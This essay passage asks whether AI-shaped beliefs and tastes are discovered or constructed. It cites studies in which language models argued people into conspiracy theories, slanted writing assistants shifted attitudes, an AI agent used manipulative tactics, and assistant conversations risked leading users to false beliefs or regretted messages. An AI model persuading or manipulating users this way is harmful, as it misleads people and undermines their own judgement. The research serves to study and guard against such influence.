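A person who learns how a preference came about may decide to keep it or drop it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test on beliefs in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Participants found the model more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory.

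The researchers then told those people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The acquired belief failed the test, but either the disclosure or the rebuttal could have caused the drop. The people whom the model had talked out of a theory gave no rating after a disclosure, so the experiment does not show whether a well-founded change would have survived one.

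Telling people that an assistant is biased can fail to stop it from changing their views. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, an assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions to people writing about public issues, and their attitudes moved towards the slant. Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Perhaps a general warning doesn't give people anything specific to reconsider, since the words they wrote feel like their own.

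People who learn of an influence can also overcorrect for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI agent's manipulative tactics. The interface reduced the change in people's beliefs, but those who had seen it still rated the agent's advice lower than others did after everyone had learned the agent's true incentive. Trust in AI in general fell among all participants. A diner who learned that the Ethiopian restaurant had paid for the recommendation might turn against food they really like.

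Later regret may be more telling than approval at the time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, looking for ones that might lead users to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave conversations that carried these risks more thumbs-up ratings than usual, but some who had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant later told it they regretted doing so, saying "it wasn't me". A lack of reported regret doesn't show that the assistant had no such influence, because users whose values had changed along with their actions would have nothing to regret, and many who did regret a message would never have told the assistant.

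### Does it survive wider experience?

A diner who still loves the Ethiopian restaurant after trying every other place on the street is more likely to have discovered a preference than one who has eaten nowhere else. But a preference can change with more experience and still have been a discovery. The diner might have been right to prefer Ethiopian food to Italian, and then found a Korean restaurant they liked even more.

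Choosing people's starting points at random would help to separate discovered from constructed preferences, and it would also make this test more precise. An assistant could recommend Ethiopian food to a random half of a group of diners and Korean food to the rest, then let everyone choose freely between the two for six months. If both halves ended up with similar favourites, the recommendations mostly helped people discover what they like rather than changing it.

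Costello and colleagues' experiment offers a rough version of this for beliefs. The two groups were about 26 points apart right after the conversations, but only about 6 points apart once the researchers had corrected the false claims, so most of the difference depended on people not hearing the other side. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still worked almost as well. For a belief, designers can ask how much of the change accurate information alone would have produced.

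Tastes can't be checked this way, and months of eating out may themselves form tastes, so two groups that end up with the same preference could have acquired it rather than discovered it. The comparison also shows only how an assistant affects diners in general. No single diner can go through both versions of the six months, so someone who now loves Ethiopian food can't learn from the comparison whether they would have loved it either way.
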